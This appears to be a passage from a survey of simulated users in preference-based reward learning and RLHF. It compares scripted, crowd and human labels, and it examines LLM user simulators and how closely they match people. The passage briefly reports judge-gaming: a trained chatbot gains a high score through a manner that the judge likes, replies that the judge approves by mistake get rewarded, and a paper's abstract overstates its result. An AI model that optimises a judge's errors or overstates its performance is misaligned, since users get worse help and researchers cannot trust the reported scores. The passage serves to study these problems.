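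The very wide spreads in the motorway and humanoid scores come mainly from differences between users, whose objectives have different scales, so the average is a poor guide to any one user's result. On the motorway, for the user who wanted the right-hand lane, the anonymous method scored 29.7 and the single model 15.9. For the user who wanted to avoid collisions, the anonymous method scored −20.5 and the single model −6.3, even though the anonymous method had predicted this user's choices more accurately (73.3% against 65.3%). Kalra and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too little variety in careful driving.

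They also left one user out of the training population and then adapted to that user with 30 labels. The anonymous method predicted 94.3% of the new user's choices in MO-Reacher and 78.0% on the motorway. These results are less surprising if the directions come mostly from the trajectories, because removing one user from the training population then changes little.

### Users built from reward models

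A larger population needs more hidden rewards than a researcher can write by hand. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, built theirs from ten existing reward models, each trained to score responses from language models. A simulated user's score is a weighted average of the ten:

R_user = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w₁₀R₁₀

Each user's weights on the ten models are positive, add up to 1, and come from a Dirichlet distribution. Its setting α controls how alike the users are: nearly every user copies one of the ten models when α is very low, while all users have similar weights and agree when it is high. The benchmark contains 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight good responses to each, chosen so that people could reasonably disagree about the best one.

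In the main experiments, Zollo and colleagues set α to 0.05 and adapted a chatbot to 1,000 new users, who each supplied up to five examples of their favourite or least favourite responses. They measured how highly each user's own formula scored the chatbot's next answer. Examples of favourites helped most, but even least favourites mislabelled as favourites led to higher scores than no examples. The examples came from stronger language models than the chatbot, so it could raise its score by imitating good writing without learning anything about the user.

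The reward-model population of simulated users was more varied than a population of 500 personas, which are short descriptions of people that a model receives as instructions. One response won a majority of votes for only about half the prompts, compared with nearly 90% for the personas. At least five of the eight responses were each at least one user's favourite for about 60% of prompts, compared with 30% for the personas. This second measure favours the reward-model population because it had twice as many members, which made it more likely that a response would get at least one vote.

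It is much less certain how this variety compares with that of people. Zollo and colleagues gave their simulated users survey questions that many Americans had answered, and compared the distributions of answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the simulated population scored 0.839, higher than any language model in the original survey study. But matching the public's overall survey answers does not show that people disagree about the benchmark's responses as much as the simulated users do. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users closely reproduce human behaviour.

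Simulated users may vary too little. Barreto and colleagues used eight reward models as users and found that the models agreed considerably, probably because each had learned an average of many people's preferences. The researchers had to discard every pair of responses on which fewer than three of the eight models dissented. In PersonalLLM, positive weights also limit variety. If all ten models prefer one response to another, every simulated user does too, however many users the researchers create.

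### Users who fit the method

Researchers can use simulated populations to find out whether a method can separate users whose differences are known, how many labels it needs, and what happens when the users agree. But they risk giving the users only the kind of differences the method can represent. Barreto and colleagues learned weighted sums of features from users whose hidden rewards were weighted sums of features. Kalra and colleagues gave each user a single objective and chose the number of directions by testing several values. Every user in PersonalLLM is a mixture of ten scores, so a method with ten suitable features could describe them all perfectly.

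Real users' preferences may not be a weighted sum of separate features. For example, a driver might like the third lane only when it is clear. A simple reward function could use two features, one that is 1 in the third lane and 0 elsewhere, and one that is 1 when the road is clear and 0 otherwise. The third lane alone should earn no reward, so its weight must be 0, and the same is true of a clear road. A clear third lane then also earns 0, even though the driver values it. A method that learns its own features could create one for a clear third lane, but nothing in its training would encourage this if all the simulated drivers care only about lanes.

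A harder test is to adapt to a kind of difference between users that was absent from training, not just to a new user. Barreto and colleagues trained on seven of their eight reward models and adapted to the eighth. This came close to such a test because they had not designed the differences between the models. With enough labels, personalisation matched or beat the single model in every case. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested a similar method on both simulated users and people. With users played by language models, five labels were enough to outperform a standard reward model. With real users, the personalised answers won 67% of comparisons against GPT-4o's default answers, though some of that advantage may have come from answers that most people would have preferred.

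## Human and simulated feedback compared on control tasks

A scripted teacher can replace people in an experiment only if agents learn much the same from its labels as from human labels. Christiano and colleagues tested this on eight simulated-robot tasks. For each task, people labelled 700 pairs of clips, and a scripted teacher that made no errors labelled 350, 700 or 1,400. The scripted teacher chose the clip that earned more of the task's reward, which the agents learning from labels could not see. The researchers also trained agents directly on that reward for comparison, and used it to measure every result.

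Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. In the worst case, 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 scripted ones. On Ant, a four-legged walking task, human labels produced a much better agent than scripted ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The task's reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less.

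The comparison is less precise than a reader might expect from eight tasks. Each result for human labels comes from a single run, while each result for scripted labels is an average of five. An author labelled two of the tasks because time was short, and contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm labelled the rest. Christiano and colleagues also removed a penalty for large torques from the rewards, so that the script would not judge clips partly on something people cannot see in a video.

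Christiano and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven Atari games with 5,500 human labels per game. Human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often matched 3,300 scripted ones. They suggest that human labels may have done worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with others working on the same run, or labelled at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of behaviour. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

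In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the game's own score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes, so it earns few points to learn from, but people gave it credit for getting closer to the car in front. As with Ant, the human labels contained useful information that the reward function lacked. Random mistakes in a script's answers would not reproduce this kind of difference.

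### A reward model that weighs moments

The usual reward model values each step on its own and counts all steps equally. A scripted teacher that adds up a hidden reward does the same, but people may not. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, dropped both assumptions. Their model gives a clip of H steps the value

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_Hr_H

The reward r_t can depend on everything in the clip up to step t, so the model can represent a preference for the order of events. The weight w_t depends on the whole clip and sets how much step t counts. As before, the Bradley–Terry formula turns the values of two clips into the probability that one is preferred to the other. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, computes both r_t and w_t.

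The weights on the steps of a clip add up to 1. Suppose a robot earns 1 for progress in each of nine steps, then −3 for flipping onto its back. With equal weights, the clip scores (9 − 3)/10, or 0.6, which is higher than the 0 the robot would score by standing still. If the flip has a weight of 0.5 and the other steps share the rest equally, the clip scores 0.5 − 1.5, or −1, and standing still is better. In a clip of an ant-like robot in a maze, the learned weights rose sharply when the robot flipped over.

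The agent, however, trains only on the rewards r_t. The weights help the network find rewards that explain the labels, but the agent does not use them to identify which moments mattered most. Kim and colleagues leave that use to future work.

The researchers labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips themselves for each dataset and compared the results with those from an error-free scripted teacher. The agents learned from recorded trajectories, without new trials. The table shows average scores over eight runs for three reward models. On the maze and walking tasks, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The arm scores are success rates.

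| Tasks | Task's own reward | Simple network: script | Simple network: people | LSTM: script | LSTM: people | Transformer: script | Transformer: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 58.8 | 26.3 | 20.2 | 39.0 | 24.3 | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 79.6 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.4 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 74.7 |

The two older reward models did worse with human labels than with scripted ones in all three groups of tasks. On the walking and hopping tasks, the LSTM was best with scripted labels but the transformer was best with human labels, so a researcher who tested only with scripted labels would have chosen the LSTM.

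However, that reversal depends on Hopper, a one-legged robot that accounts for all of the transformer's lead with human labels. Hopper scores varied widely between runs, often with a standard deviation above 30. On the two-legged walker, the LSTM was level or slightly ahead. In the maze, the transformer's average scores were similar with human and scripted labels, but its scores on individual datasets differed widely. In one dataset from the large maze it scored 42.4 with human labels and 23.1 with scripted ones, and in the other it scored 19.6 and 44.5.

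#### Why the labels differed

Kim and colleagues also compared people's answers with the script's, and report that disagreement was "quite high" in every task. In one maze example, the script chose the robot closer to the goal even though that robot had flipped over, while people chose the other one. In a walking example, the script's choice did not account for the robot falling.

Part of this disagreement comes from the instructions. Kim and colleagues told the labellers to mark down a fallen robot even if it was closer to the goal, but gave the script no such rule. A script with a penalty for falling would presumably have matched the labellers' choices more often. The result is good evidence that benchmark rewards omit things people care about, but weaker evidence that human judgement is hard to write down.

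### Labels from a crowd

Kim and colleagues were experts labelling their own experiment. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) paid about 100 people with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. Each worker read a description of the task and saw five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. The researchers then discarded labels from workers whose answers too rarely matched a small set of expert answers.

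The next table compares the crowd's labels with those of a scripted teacher. IQL, CQL and TD3BC are algorithms for learning a policy from recorded trajectories. The scores use the same scale from random to expert, and each is an average over several datasets with three runs per dataset.

| Algorithm | Reward network | Walking: script | Walking: crowd | Maze: script | Maze: crowd | Robot hand: script | Robot hand: crowd |
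|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | Simple | 73.7 | 73.3 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 49.3 |
| IQL | Transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 | 57.7 | 56.1 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| CQL | Simple | 50.9 | 50.1 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 |
| CQL | Transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 | 45.6 | 50.1 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| TD3BC | Simple | 74.8 | 51.9 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| TD3BC | Transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

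The script's labels gave the better score in eight of nine comparisons with the simple network, but the crowd's labels did so in six of nine with the transformer. Most of the gaps are small, but with TD3BC on the walking tasks, switching to the transformer moved the crowd's labels from 23 points behind to 8 points ahead. This pattern makes sense because the script adds up a reward for each step, exactly as the simple network assumes, so testing them together makes both look better than they otherwise would.

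The crowd did even better on tasks with images. With 2,000 labels per game, agents trained on the crowd's labels outscored those trained on the script's in all five Atari games. Three of the differences were tiny, but in Breakout the crowd-trained agent scored 33.5 and the script-trained agent 3.0. In many short clips of such games no points are scored, so a script that counts points often can't rank one clip above another, which may explain part of the gap.

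In three simulated driving tasks, agents trained on the crowd's labels succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for agents trained on the script's labels. An agent trained on the reward behind the script, which the researchers had carefully built from eight factors, reached 70%. The crowd's advantage over the script came mostly from turning left across traffic, where the success rates were 70% and 52%. Yuan and colleagues describe the driving learned from the crowd's labels as more conservative and more faithful to the rules.

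Screening workers could remove the differences in preference that a personalised agent needs to learn. In a test on the left-turn task, the examples and screening raised the crowd's agreement with the experts to 98%. High agreement is desirable when everybody is labelling the same task, but a worker who sincerely preferred a quicker turn would look inaccurate.

### Outcomes and decisions

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) offers a more specific explanation of why people differ from scripts. Scripted teachers usually judge clips by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside the clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible.

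When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V*(first state) − [partial return + V*(last state)]

where V* is the return that an ideal agent would collect from that state onwards. This is also the sum of the step-by-step regrets that trigger stops in the simulated supervisor of Baur and colleagues.

For example, an agent in a corridor might lose 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. It starts five steps from the goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away.

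| Clip | V* at the start | Partial return | V* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so a user who judges by them chooses each clip half the time. A user who judges by regret, with β = 1, chooses the first clip with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2%.

The same problem affects the visit counter on the motorway. Two short clips in which the car never enters the third lane both score 0, even if one ends with that lane open beside the car and the other with a lorry blocking the way. A driver who likes the third lane might well prefer the first clip.

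#### What people did

Knox and colleagues recruited people online to judge a delivery van moving on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, lost a few for each move, and gained a few for collecting coins. Before judging, participants learned these values, expressed as dollars, and drove the van themselves. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the task or preferred to hit a sheep, which left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

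Regret predicted the labels better than partial return did. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer the person gave. Regret still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer clips that ended in a better position relative to where they began.

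With sets of about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the partial-return model did, but with about 180 labels or more, both always did. Knox and colleagues chose a second batch of pairs specifically to improve results for the partial-return model. Without that batch, it led to policies worse than random movement.

One reason is that comparisons of partial return cannot reveal a constant added to every step's reward. This matters here because the delivery task can end early, so the constant can change which actions count as mistakes, and therefore the regrets. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels of every kind from a user who judges by regret reveal a reward with the right set of best policies, whereas labels from a user who judges by partial return may not.

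The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action, which Knox and colleagues deliberately made difficult in the delivery task. Because the participants had learned somebody else's reward, the experiment shows how people turn known values into labels, but not what they would have wanted from the van if left to decide.

### Simulating a person who judges decisions

A script could judge by regret, but it would need V* for every state it sees, which means solving the task first. That was too expensive in the traffic, insulin and lockdown simulations that Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their script added up the rewards over whole trajectories instead. The reason becomes clear from the difference in regret between two trajectories, A and B:

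regret_B − regret_A = (G_A − G_B) + [V*(end of A) − V*(end of B)] − [V*(start of A) − V*(start of B)]

If the two trajectories have the same start state and the same end state, both brackets are 0. The difference in regret then equals the difference in return, so the two kinds of user give the same labels. With short clips, the brackets are rarely 0. By this reasoning, scoring whole motorway drives is safer than scoring 50-step clips of Pong, because a clip's score doesn't account for the position it leads to.

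The drawback is that one label may cover thousands of steps. An episode in the insulin simulation lasts 5,760 steps, which makes it much harder for the learner to identify the ones that mattered.

The method tested with these labels is relevant to personalisation because it keeps the designer's existing reward and learns a correction to add to it. The user compares trajectories from the current agent with those from a reference policy, such as one that imitates existing practice. If the designer's reward already ranks a pair correctly, the training loss discourages any change. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the loss favours lowering the reward of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one.

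By the end of training on four simulated tasks, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. But a script generated all the labels. The experiment avoids one known difference between scripts and people, but it does not show how well people could compare such long trajectories.

### Teaching people to fit the formula

Researchers usually change the formula to fit people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, used the delivery task to show that people can also be influenced to fit the formula. It tested three ways of moving people's answers towards partial return or regret, comparing each with a control group.

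First, they displayed the partial return or regret beside each clip, without telling people to use the number. Each group had about 40 people, and in both versions the answers moved clearly towards the displayed quantity. This is only a demonstration, since the number is calculated from the reward that researchers would normally be trying to learn.

Second, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate either partial return or regret and gave them practice with feedback. With ten people per group, both kinds of training worked in the delivery task. Other participants trained on the delivery task and then labelled a spaceship task with different rewards. Training in partial return still had an effect there, but training in regret did not. Those trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them out. The untrained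 group's answers were also already fairly close to regret, which left less room for improvement.

Third, the researchers changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, the question about outcomes moved answers slightly towards partial return, and the question about decisions had no statistically significant effect. In a version of the task with random teleports, a question intended to focus people on expected results moved answers significantly towards regret instead.

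The significance tests likely understate the uncertainty, because they treat each label as a separate observation when labels from one person are probably related, and each group had only nine or ten people. Labels that agreed better with a formula did not always produce a better reward. People trained to judge by partial return did so, but the rewards learned from their labels led to good policies less often than those learned from the control group's labels, because partial return still does not identify the missing constant.

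In the experiment on wording, small changes in the question changed participants' answers, even though they had all learned the same reward. This matters for personalised agents because asking a driver which clip is "better" may produce a different reward model from asking which clip the driver would rather have sat through. A scripted teacher cannot reveal this problem because it does not interpret a question.

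### What people expect of the agent

Regret compares the agent's behaviour with that of an ideal agent, but people may have a less capable one in mind. Suppose completing an overtake is worth 2 points, a crash is worth −20, and staying behind the lorry is worth 0. Overtaking is then worth 2 for a perfect driver, but on average 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 20 = −2.4 for a driver who crashes one time in five. Two people with identical values could therefore label the same clip differently if they disagree about the agent's skill.

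*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) builds this into the formula by replacing the ideal agent with the one the person imagines. It also proves that if the person misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained policy's return falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), which is 10 points when δ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The proof assumes error-free labels on single steps and a policy that follows every label exactly.

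They then tested the idea with simulated labels on a small grid with cliffs, where the agent sometimes moved at random. When it did so half the time, labels generated by assuming a perfect agent led to an average return of −8.45, because the agent learned to walk too close to the edge. Labels generated by assuming the correct amount of randomness led to −7.36. But when the agent moved at random 10% of the time, assuming a perfect agent led to a higher return than assuming the true figure (3.11 compared with 1.47).

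#### A study of drivers' passengers

To test whether beliefs affect real labels, Dandekar and colleagues used videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious.

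The researchers collected data from 259 people and analysed 46 in each group, after attention checks and equalising group sizes. They used only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more strongly than did those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crashes is more likely to be the more cautious one, by a margin of 31 percentage points.

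Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The study is therefore evidence that beliefs about the agent can change labels, but it doesn't show how far ordinary labellers' beliefs are from the truth. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people representative examples of the current agent's behaviour before asking for labels, and warn that someone could manipulate labellers by choosing which examples they see.

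A fixed hidden reward does not capture how a person's wishes can change during training. A person may approve of cautious driving while the agent is clumsy and of faster driving once it has improved. The two sets of labels would be contradictory for a learner that assumes fixed wishes.

### Advice while the agent learns

The experiments so far used comparisons between clips. Bignold and colleagues also studied people who gave advice on individual actions as an agent learned. They took an accuracy of 48.47% and an availability of 26.86% from their human trial, and later used these figures for "realistic" simulated users who approve or disapprove of the agent's actions.

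These figures are far less favourable than those of most scripted teachers. The formula used for the Mountain Car advisers, availability × (2 × accuracy − 1), gives an average signal for a correct action of 0.2686 × (2 × 0.4847 − 1), or about −0.008. On average, such an adviser's feedback is almost useless and very slightly misleading.

An average accuracy of 48% could mean that everyone was guessing, or that some people were nearly always right while others had misunderstood the task. A simulated user that draws each error independently at the average rate represents only the first case. In the second case, a learner could do well by working out which people to trust. Accuracy also depends on what the researchers count as correct, so a low figure may partly reflect people who were judging something else.

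### Shared tasks and personal wishes

Most of these comparisons use a task with the same goal for everyone. Christiano et al., Kim et al. and Yuan et al. told people what good behaviour looked like, then measured the agents by a benchmark's reward or success rate. In the delivery task, participants learned the reward before they labelled anything. Such experiments test whether people can communicate a goal they have been given, which is easier to measure than whether an agent suits them.

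Some experiments used goals that no benchmark reward covered. Christiano and colleagues used 900 labels to train a one-legged robot to do backflips, and about 1,300 to train a car in Enduro to stay level with other cars. Kim and colleagues used 300 to train the one-legged robot to do double backflips. These goals resemble personal wishes because somebody simply wanted the behaviour. But the researchers supplied the labels and judged the results themselves, and they had no scripted teacher for comparison.

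Yuan and colleagues came closer to letting a user adjust the agent's behaviour. Crowd workers compared clips of a two-legged walker separately for speed, stride, torso height, use of each leg and how human the walk looked. The resulting policy took a target strength for each quality as an input. When the researchers changed the targets every 200 steps, the walker's speed and height changed accordingly. They chose the targets themselves, so the experiment did not test whether the policy would satisfy a user who wanted a particular walk.

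The driving study by Dandekar and colleagues let people weigh speed against caution for themselves, with no correct answer. However, it compared group averages and did not train an agent on anyone's choices.

Dynamic fusion has been tested only with simulated users, by Palattuparambil and colleagues. With people, it might run into difficulty before it combines any policies, because it needs a numerical score for each trajectory. Christiano and colleagues found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for continuous movement. If a driver scored two equally good drives 11 and 7, the recurrent network would have to fit a difference that has nothing to do with the third lane.

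## Language models as simulated users

A scripted teacher can score an agent but cannot explain what the agent did wrong. A large language model that plays the user, called an LLM simulator, can answer questions, complain and correct mistakes in ordinary language. It can also represent preferences that are awkward to write as a formula. One sentence can describe a driver who likes the third lane only when it is clear, whereas a visit counter would need a new rule.

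Researchers put such sentences in a *profile*, a description of the user included in the model's instructions. At each turn, the simulator reads the profile and the conversation so far, then writes the user's next message. To train an agent, researchers still need a number. They can ask the simulator for a rating, or have a second language model, called a *judge*, grade the agent's reply. The agent can also benefit from a correction that isn't converted to a number, for example by saving it in memory.

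With a scripted teacher, researchers can check the trained agent against the hidden reward. An LLM simulator is based only on a description, so researchers usually need another language model to judge whether the agent's behaviour satisfies the description.

### Rewarding an agent for learning about the user

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, trained a small chatbot to work out who it was talking to and adapt its replies. Their method, RLPA, repeats this loop:

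1. **Set up the user.** GPT-4o-mini receives a profile with fields such as age, occupation and interests. It plays somebody chatting with a new online contact, and may reveal at most 15% of the profile in one message.
2. **Guess and reply.** The chatbot reads the conversation, writes down its best guess at the profile, and then writes a reply.
3. **Score the guess.** A language model counts how many items in the guess match the true profile.
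4. **Score the reply.** GPT-4o-mini, again in the role of the user, decides whether it wants to keep talking.
5. **Update the chatbot.** A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to earn more of both rewards over a conversation of up to ten turns.

The reward for the guess is

2 × matching items / (items guessed + items in the true profile)

If the true profile has ten items and the chatbot guesses five, four of them correctly, it receives a reward of 8/15, or 0.53. Adding five wrong guesses would lower this to 8/20, or 0.40, so the chatbot gains nothing from filling every field at random. The reply receives a separate reward of 1 if it is natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative, and 0 otherwise. In the example with five guesses, the total reward for the turn is 1.53 with a good reply and 0.53 with a bad one.

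Zhao and colleagues tested the chatbot on 74 new simulated users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The share of replies that passed rose from 8.0% before training to 73.4% afterwards. They write in the abstract that the chatbot surpassed GPT-4o, but GPT-4o scored slightly higher in their results, with 74.6%. GPT-4o also scored higher, by 54.7% to 52.7%, on a second set of users whose profiles had unfamiliar fields.

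Much of the improvement had little to do with learning about the user. Every conversation with the 74 users opened with "Hello", which contained no information about them. After training, 62.2% of the chatbot's first replies passed, compared with none before, so it had evidently learned a manner that the judge generally rated well. The pass rate rose to 79.7% by the tenth turn, and only this further rise could reflect what the chatbot had learned about each person.

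The test also closely resembles the training, with the same instructions for the simulated users and the same criteria for the judges. People checked 300 of the training rewards and agreed with 87% of them, but the judge had approved 21 of the 158 replies that people rejected. Training encourages a chatbot to produce more of whatever the judge approves, including replies it approves by mistake.

### Corrections and changing preferences

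When Zhao and colleagues changed a user's profile at the sixth turn, the chatbot's pass rate was 70.3% at that turn and 82.4% by the ninth. A chatbot can infer such a change from the user's next few messages, but an agent that acts on a saved preference may never receive any sign of it.

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep written notes about each user. The agent searches its notes before acting and can ask one question if they aren't enough to decide. If it then chooses wrongly, the user corrects it and the agent updates its notes, while the underlying model stays the same.

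Software supplied all of this feedback, although the paper's title suggests that people did. In household tasks, a language model played 40 users, answering questions and commenting on the results. In shopping tasks with 20 simulated users, a language model answered questions before each purchase, and a rule-based program judged the purchase and named any unsuitable feature.

The agents first learned each user's preferences and took a test without feedback. Liang and colleagues then changed the preferences, let the agents learn again, and gave them a second test. The table shows the percentage of test tasks the agents completed correctly.

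| Agent | Household: first test | Household: after the change | Shopping: first test | Shopping: after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. It relied on its old notes, so it rarely asked anything. Adding questions to corrections raised the final household score by only half a point, less than the margin of error. Questions were more useful during learning, because they prevented many early mistakes.

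Liang and colleagues also prove that corrections matter when preferences change. Suppose a user switches from one option to another at a random point in 100 tasks, and nothing in the requests reveals the switch. An agent that ignores corrections will make at least 25 mistakes on average, while an agent that learns from its first correction will make only one. Questions help when the agent doesn't know the preference in the first place. An ideal question with three possible answers cuts the chance of a wrong choice to a third, so two such questions cut it to a ninth.

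The proof assumes that users answer truthfully and that each correction identifies the right action. The simulated users came close to meeting these assumptions. In one example, the user explained that herbal tea used to be their favourite but they now preferred coffee. A real person might drink the tea without correcting the agent. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

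### Counting the cost of questions

An agent's questions take up the user's time, and some users dislike them. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed the reward to account for both. They rewrote precise software and research tasks as vague requests, then gave the precise version to a simulator that could answer the agent's questions. They also defined 20 preferences about the interaction, such as wanting no questions. The agent trained with 12 of these, and the tests added the other eight.

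The agent's reward is the sum of three parts:

- **Task:** a score for the result, such as 1 for a correct answer.
- **Questions:** a bonus of 0.05 if the precise request answers every question, a penalty of 0.1 for each question the user cannot answer, and a penalty of 0.5 for each one that would require the user to do extra work.
- **Preference:** a bonus of 0.05 for following the user's preference, and a penalty for each violation.

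An agent that solves the task and follows the preference, but asks one question the user cannot answer, earns 1 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.95. Training limits the total to between 0 and 1, so bonuses for interacting well with the user cannot raise a score that is already 1.

On a task of finding the parts of a program that needed changing, Sun and colleagues rewarded the agent for both task performance and consideration for the user. Its task score rose from 38.6 to 56.3, and its preference score rose from 69.1 to 89.3. When they rewarded only task performance, the task score was almost the same, at 56.8, but the agent became less considerate, and its preference score fell to 57.4.

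The preference score covers only sessions in which the agent asked at least one question. Fixed rules graded six of the 20 preferences, and a language model graded the other 14.

### Letting the simulator set the reward

A separate judge adds to the cost of training and may not assess a reply as the user would. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) therefore trained simulators to rate the assistant themselves. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and ChatGPT. Before writing each message, the simulator produces a private assessment that includes the user's thoughts, whether the assistant followed the instruction, and a rating from 1 to 5, which can serve as the reward.

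People wrote the messages in the training data, but Gemini 3.1 Pro read the conversations and wrote the ratings, because WildChat does not record what users privately thought of each reply.

Naous and colleagues then used several simulators to train a small assistant and tested it on 1,024 requests. Each request had a checklist, and another language model judged which items the assistant's answers met. The satisfaction figures in the table are the percentages of items met, and do not measure how satisfied a user felt.

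| Simulator | Source of the reward | Checklist satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | None | 28.8% |
| Prompted to play a user | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted to play a user | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Trained on users' messages | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Trained on messages and assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Trained on messages and assessments | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

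Every version improved the assistant by at least 11 points, but the best and worst were less than two points apart, so another round of training could easily change the ranking. The saving in computation is clearer, since training with a separate judge took 2.24 times as much computation as training with the new simulator's own ratings.

### How closely simulators resemble people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compares simulators with people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The 165 tasks involve airline bookings and online shopping. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers, with three conversations per task, and had 31 LLM simulators play the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

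They summarised the comparison in the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six scores out of 100. Four of the scores compare behaviour: communication style, the amount of information given, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth compares how often the agent succeeds with the simulator and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares their ratings of the agent. Each measure of behaviour uses the formula

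similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (simulator's value + people's value)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs. The similarity is 100 × 30.6/64.3, or 47.6.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 87.6 for its reactions to errors but only 45.1 for communication style. These scores are based on averages over many conversations, not on comparisons of individual customers.

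These differences generally made simulated users easier for the agent to help. Of the messages people sent, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. When returning an air purifier, one person took eight turns to supply the details that GPT-4o gave in three. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate people than with people themselves, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role's instructions.

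#### Lenient ratings

The simulators also rated the agent differently from people. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1 in detail and found that it overrated how human the agent seemed by 1.11 points on a three-point scale, and willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Training on such ratings could reward an agent for a manner that people find robotic.

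The benchmark's automatic check was also a poor substitute for human judgement. It compares the final state of a database with the expected one, and people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check.

#### An attempt to repair the simulator

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the differences by instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human figure of 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human figure of 6%, and emotional language became rarer instead of more common. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small trial of one prompt, so better instructions might still help.

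The study tested models ranging from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All are older than the strongest models available in December 2026, so the results do not show how well current models imitate users. Newer models may not do better, because greater general ability did not reliably make simulators more realistic, except among the GPT models.

The human results have limits too. The participants lived in the United States and were acting out a customer's problem instead of solving their own. A language model also screened their conversations and removed those it rated as poor, which may have made the human group look more consistent than real customers are.

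#### Less and more favourable results

In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri and colleagues also studied τ-bench's shopping tasks and concluded that LLM simulators are unreliable proxies for people. They examined differences between demographic groups, which an average over all customers can hide.

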